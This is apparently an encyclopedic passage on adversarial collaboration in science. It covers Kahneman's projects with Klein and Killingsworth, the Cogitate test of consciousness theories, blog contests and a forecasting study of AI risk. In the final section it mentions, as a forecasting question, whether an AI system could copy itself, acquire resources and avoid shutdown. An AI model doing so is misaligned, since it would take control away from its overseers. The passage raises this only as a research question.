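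Kahneman and Klein also disagreed in a joint interview, McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*. Kahneman thought checklists were most useful in uncertain situations, where they restrain overconfidence. Klein liked them for pilots before takeoff, but thought uncertain situations call for judgment that a checklist leaves out. Kahneman was also more suspicious of intuition about unusual problems, and wanted executives to postpone it until they had studied the problem. Klein worried that methods for preventing errors can also prevent insights.

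The article's subtitle is *A Failure to Disagree*, and in it Kahneman and Klein write that they found themselves "agreeing most of the time". In *Conversations With Kahneman*, a memoir he wrote after Kahneman's death in 2024, Klein calls the subtitle "somewhat misleading because we disagreed all the time", and says that Kahneman had pushed hard for it. According to Klein, they began by trying to persuade each other and soon gave up. Once, when Klein thought they were close to a final draft, Kahneman met him at the door and said, "I am feeling mischievous today," meaning that he wanted major changes. Kahneman's lecture is closer to Klein's account than the subtitle is. In it, he said that they had agreed on the boundaries of intuition but "did not really agree", because Klein still admired experts and Kahneman still enjoyed seeing smug ones fall flat.

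The work took Kahneman and Klein six or seven years, by Kahneman's count, and both had to overcome objections from colleagues who did not want them to collaborate. That was a lot of time and effort for conclusions that, as they acknowledge, other researchers had largely anticipated. The new development was that a leading critic of expert intuition and a leading admirer of it both endorsed these conclusions. Neither had risked having a prediction proved wrong, and they could agree partly because they had spent their careers studying different experts.

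### Income and happiness

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey and reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. This became one of Kahneman's best-known findings, but Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, reported that happiness keeps rising. Kahneman, by then in his eighties, asked Killingsworth to collaborate (Sunstein, *The Nobel Winner Who Liked to Collaborate With His Adversaries*, 2024). Barbara Mellers again served as arbiter, and Deaton did not take part.

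Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, began by accepting both findings as real. They reanalyzed Killingsworth's data rather than collecting more. The data consisted of 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults. An app had asked them at random moments how they felt, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Kahneman and Deaton's data came from yes-or-no questions about the previous day.

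The authors guessed that the plateau existed only among unhappy people. To check, they compared people at the same percentile of happiness within each income group, instead of comparing only the group averages. Someone at the 15th percentile, for example, was less happy than 85% of people with a similar income. They then measured how steeply happiness at each percentile rose with the logarithm of income, which counts every doubling of income the same. They measured this separately below and above $100,000, roughly the old threshold adjusted for inflation.

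| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

For the lowest three percentiles in the table, the slope above $100,000 was not significantly different from zero, and at the 20th percentile its significance was borderline. The authors concluded that happiness stops rising at about $100,000 for the least happy 15 to 20%. For people in the middle, happiness rose steadily with income. Near the top, at the 85th percentile, it rose faster above $100,000 than below, which none of the authors had expected. These effects are small. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, out of 100, than the typical person with $15,000. The figures compare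 different people at one time, so they do not show how a raise would affect anyone's happiness.

Both sides admitted mistakes in print. Kahneman and Deaton's questions had been too easy to answer cheerfully. At high incomes, the average score for positive feelings was 89% of the maximum, so the questions could identify unhappy people but could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. The joint paper compares them to a test for dementia, which reveals little about differences among healthy people. Killingsworth had looked only at averages and missed that the least happy people followed a different pattern. Of all Kahneman's projects with opponents, this one has the clearest concessions. It may have helped that they were arguing about how to analyse existing data, and that each could keep part of his original finding.

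That convenience is also the new account's weak point. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, called the account "conciliatory" and pointed out that the authors had taken the $100,000 threshold from Kahneman's earlier work instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold, and they didn't mention that it did jump among the unhappiest 15%. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found no strong evidence that it flattened. Any flattening was only above $200,000, where there were few people.

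Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reached a different conclusion from the same data. He kept the assumption of two straight lines with a break between them, but estimated the break point from the data and found it between $175,000 and $250,000. Above $200,000, happiness was flat at every level he tested, including among the happiest people. But only three of the income categories, containing about 9% of the sample, lie above $200,000, and Bennedsen says that more research is needed.

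The two critics disagree about whether there is a plateau, but neither found a break at $100,000 when he estimated its location from the data. Killingsworth and colleagues had a sensible reason to fix the threshold in advance, since they wanted to know whether the old pattern would reappear in the same place. But this test cannot show that the break is at $100,000 rather than somewhere else. Perhaps an outsider was more likely to object, because the $100,000 threshold suited both opponents.

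### Messy results and unbeaten theories

Kahneman gave his lecture before the income paper came out, so his verdict there covers the three experimental projects on regret, Linda and money. He said that all of them "ended up with messy and incoherent results", and in each one both sides made predictions that failed. This had disappointed him at first, but he had come to think it desirable. He argued that researchers don't fully notice how much they favor experiments that are likely to support their views. This bias enters at the design stage, so publishing every result would not remove it. An opponent pushes for the experiments that a researcher would rather avoid. Since neither side is likely to concede, he thought it might be best for both to be wrong.

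Kahneman thought these failures mattered despite the 15-point effect. One could object that if a theorist can always add an assumption after seeing the result, no result counts against the theory, and it doesn't matter who chose the experiment. Kahneman answered with a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, between theories that develop in response to surprising results and theories that are only defended against them. He said that everyone can eventually tell which kind a theory is, "except perhaps the theorist". His example was behavioral priming, whose researchers never conceded, though graduate students now know not to base their careers on it.

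This answer is good but incomplete. The people who need to be persuaded are mostly onlookers, but they need to see the adjustments being made. Hertwig and Kahneman published their failed predictions along with their new explanations, whereas the audience at the 1980s conference heard two good talks that avoided the disagreement. Kahneman's best example of a theory losing support without its defenders' consent is priming, but adversarial collaboration had very little to do with that. Priming lost its standing through failed replications and a bitter public controversy. Kahneman had suggested that priming laboratories replicate one another's results, but almost nobody acted on the suggestion.

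An adjustment also has to be tested. Kahneman's claim about wistful regret was tested and turned out to be half right. Other researchers produced evidence against his explanation of the second Linda experiment only twenty years later. How much a single test can achieve depends on how definite the theory is. Kahneman told Walker that Treisman took extreme positions and was sometimes wrong, while he himself was sometimes hard to refute "because I'm fairly vague". An opponent can make a vague theorist commit to one prediction, but if that prediction fails, the theory may still be loose enough to accommodate the result.

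## Use by other researchers and in online debate

### Psychology

Kahneman's projects with opponents happened because someone, usually Kahneman, proposed them. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock wanted such projects to depend less on chance, so they founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, which helps opponents in the social sciences set up joint studies. It asks participants to describe each other's positions in terms the other side accepts as fair, design a test that both agree could change their minds, and publish the result together whichever side it favours.

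The 2001 rules already included the joint test and the joint paper. The requirement to describe the opponent's position fairly is new, and it addresses Kahneman's complaint that critics attack caricatures. The requirements do not mention an arbiter. In Times Higher Education's *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together*, Clark said that the procedure provides "a moderating voice" that objects when researchers set up a study to get the result they want. In one project, the team decided that the usual authoritarianism scales had been designed to make conservatives look more authoritarian. They examined 50 available tests and discarded all but one.

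Clark and Tetlock also helped to survey participants about their experience of adversarial collaboration. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) searched in 2022 for adversarial collaborations that had produced new data. They found 18 projects, including the studies of goal setting, regret, Linda and loss aversion, and wrote to all 87 people involved. Only 29 replied, from 13 projects. Every respondent's project had led to a publication or was close to it, so the survey covers only people for whom the procedure had worked at least well enough to finish. Two of the three researchers also run an organisation that promotes the procedure.

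Most participants said an adversarial collaboration was harder than their other projects and took more time, mainly because they had to agree on methods. One found the start nerve-racking because the opponent was "roughly 10 times more accomplished". But several thought arguing before the data came in had saved them from arguing afterward. When asked about personal conflict, participants most often said there had been none. Most rated the resulting paper above their other work, and none rated it below. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those would want the right opponent or question.

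The answers about changed views were less encouraging. About 34% said they or their opponent had shifted, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. No one said the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues suggest that people whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer. They also admit that the pattern could reflect motivated reasoning, which would make it an example of the 15-point effect. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it relied on people's later recall of their views instead of measuring them before and after.

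Three respondents had been arbiters. They paused heated meetings and sometimes negotiated with each side in separate email threads. One analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she could not favour either side. The arbiters also saw which choices each team would have made alone, and thought these would have led to confident, contradictory papers. This supports Kahneman's argument that bias enters when researchers design a study. One arbiter had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results had not yet called for it, because both sides had usually been exaggerating.

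None of this answers Chris Ferguson's doubt that hostile camps would ever agree to take part. He gives two reasons in Jussim's exchange with him and Clark. The first is that academics fear humiliation, and journals have some interest in humiliating them, since angry replies are fun to read and editors have more or less told him that they sell. The second is that many disputes in social science have a moral side, and someone who thinks an opponent's views are wicked has no reason to help produce a result that might support the wrong policy.

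Clark responds that publishers, employers and funders should reward researchers for working with their critics. Jussim concedes that Ferguson is probably mostly right about how people behave now, but points out that preregistration and larger samples also had advocates for years before they suddenly caught on. That is a reason to keep trying, but the comparison is imperfect because a researcher can preregister a study without anyone else's consent.

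The projects that do happen seem to fit Ferguson's view. The survey respondents most often advised choosing an opponent carefully, and they wanted one who was open and curious. Jussim describes his own project, which repeated a small but famous 2012 study of sexism in science hiring. The disagreement was fairly mild, since two of the researchers expected the finding not to hold up and the other two thought it more likely to hold up, though probably with a smaller effect. Jussim reports that they found a bias against male applicants, the reverse of the original result, and he doubts that it will persuade committed believers.

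Isch and colleagues suggest that when a theory's main supporters refuse to take part, organisers could recruit less prominent colleagues who share their views. This would get more studies done, but without the signatures of leading figures on both sides, which were part of what made Kahneman's work with Klein valuable.

### Consciousness research

Consciousness researchers have used adversarial collaboration on the largest scale. In 2018, the Cogitate Consortium began planning a test of two theories whose leading supporters had agreed to take part. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain playing a central part. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi of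 the University of Wisconsin and colleagues, holds that consciousness is the capacity of a network to influence itself as a whole. Its supporters think the network responsible is probably toward the back of the brain.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants watched for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Each method makes up for some weakness in the others. For example, MRI shows location well but is slow,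 while the electrodes are fast and precise but cover only parts of the brain.

The theorists helped design the experiment and preregistered their predictions, along with what would count as failure. Researchers who supported neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what a person sees? | Predicted: mainly at the back, with the prefrontal cortex adding nothing. This held. | Predicted: in the prefrontal cortex too. This held for the type of image, but mostly failed for the direction it faced. |
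| How does activity change while the image is visible? | Predicted: activity at the back lasts as long as the image. This held overall, but information about direction faded. | Predicted: a prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it disappears. The second burst was missing. |
| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted: areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts. Any synchrony was brief. | Predicted: the prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly. The planned measure did not find this, but one added later did. |

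Ferrante and colleagues considered the lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the missing burst when the image disappeared the most direct challenge to workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis. Weak equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the same method detected responses to the image's disappearance in visual areas and to its appearance in the prefrontal cortex.

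The theorists responded much as Kahneman had expected. In their part of the discussion, the supporters of integrated information theory said that the results favoured their overall view. They attributed the missing synchrony to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, or to a wrong guess about its frequency. The supporters of workspace theory suggested that participants had stopped thinking about each image before it vanished and might never have consciously noticed its disappearance, which told them nothing useful. They also said that the prefrontal cortex spreads its code across intermingled neurons, which makes the code hard to read with electrodes that each pool the activity of tens of thousands of cells. A separate defence, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, objects that the experiment used only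 clearly visible images and so could not test the theory's central claims about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

These objections may be good, but they could have been raised before the results came in. Everyone knew beforehand that the images would be clearly visible and that their disappearance would be irrelevant to the task, and the theorists had endorsed the design. Some of the new explanations are at least testable. The workspace theorists proposed making the disappearance more interesting by having the object slip behind a screen. If the second burst still failed to appear, that would count against their explanation.

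Any result of this kind would also have had a limited effect. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily test the mathematical or computational core of either theory, so they tested claims about where in the brain it operates. A theorist can therefore give up the claim about location and keep the theory. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, add that rival theorists define "consciousness" differently and interpret the evidence accordingly, and that nobody knows what evidence would change a given researcher's mind. The rule asking opponents to name such evidence in advance was supposed to solve this problem. In Cogitate the theorists did name failures that would count against their theories, but they had not promised to change their minds if those failures occurred.

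The presenters at the first public showing of the results, in New York in 2023, seem to have anticipated this. According to Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues, they quoted Kahneman's remark that "no one changes their mind" from the stage. Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from* reports that Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, conceded a bet that evening. He had bet the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that neuroscientists would work out how the brain produces consciousness within 25 years. He could concede without giving up his theory because the bet was about whether anyone had solved the problem.

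More trouble came from people outside the collaboration. According to the New York Times (2025), Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and judged that it did not meaningfully test the theories. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Tononi and his colleagues later replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". This was the kind of angry science Kahneman wanted to replace, but the rules could not prevent it because they bind only those who accept them. Other critics made the more useful point that rival theories could have produced the same predictions. A joint experiment is designed to distinguish between the theories whose supporters take part, and may reveal little about others.

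Cogitate kept most of the 2001 rules. A neutral team acted as arbiter, the opponents committed themselves in advance, and everyone signed one article, with separate statements from each side. The project took seven years from planning to publication, a long time given that the inventors of the procedure had warned that delay breeds discord. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". It is too early to judge whether they will, though Lau said he had no impression that the results had affected the theories.

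Further tests are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing the same two theories in monkeys and mice. In animals, researchers can interfere with a brain region to see whether it is necessary for consciousness, whereas Cogitate could only record brain activity.

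Another project compares integrated information theory with two theories that Cogitate did not test. One of them, based on active inference, holds that what people consciously see changes only when they actively look or shift their attention. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) plan to test this with an illusion in which a motionless target seems to vanish when a pattern moves around it. In one condition, participants will move their eyes to where the target was. In the other, they will keep their eyes still while the display shifts to replay those earlier eye movements, so the visual input is the same in both. If the theory is right, the target should reappear sooner when participants move their eyes.

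Robinson and colleagues also improve on the 2001 rules. Each theorist records how confident they are in each prediction, and the final analysis gives more weight to those made with more confidence. This should make it harder for theorists to dismiss a failed prediction as unimportant. It might also tempt them to protect themselves by expressing little confidence in any prediction, but readers would at least see that they had.

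### Online debate and AI forecasting

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, adapted adversarial collaboration for people without laboratories. In 2018 and 2019 he held contests on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in which readers who disagreed about a question wrote a joint review of the existing evidence. The reviews covered subjects such as compulsory childhood vaccination, whether eating meat does more harm than good, and whether eating less slows ageing.

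The contests kept the single joint article and dropped most of the other 2001 rules. Participants had no arbiter and collected no new data, so they did not have to make predictions that might fail. Kahneman recommended a similar format, a joint article without an experiment, for some disputes. This format can improve on two opposing essays, because each writer can insist on including studies the other would rather omit. But it depends heavily on the two writers' goodwill, since there is no arbiter to settle their disagreements or to publish if one of them quits. It also suits some questions better than others. Whether eating less slows ageing is a question about evidence, but the harm in eating meat depends partly on how much animals matter, and two people could agree on every study and still disagree about that.

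The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, studied a dispute in which the decisive evidence may be decades away. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The worried group were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Neither group moved far toward the other. At the end of the project, the typical estimate was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics.

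The organisers asked participants to look for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This approach puts numbers on the 2001 rule about naming results that would change one's mind. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, and would raise it to 19% if the testers found such a system but lower it to 9% if they did not. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that they will, her expected estimate is still 10%, as it should be, but the average change is 1.8 points. A question is of little use if one answer would change her estimate by 30 points but she is almost certain of the other answer.

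The participants expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the disagreement came more from different views about the longer term, and about how to reason when there is little direct evidence, than from misunderstanding or different expectations for the years to 2030. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the typical estimates were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI might do serious damage and how bad it would be, which the original question had partly hidden.
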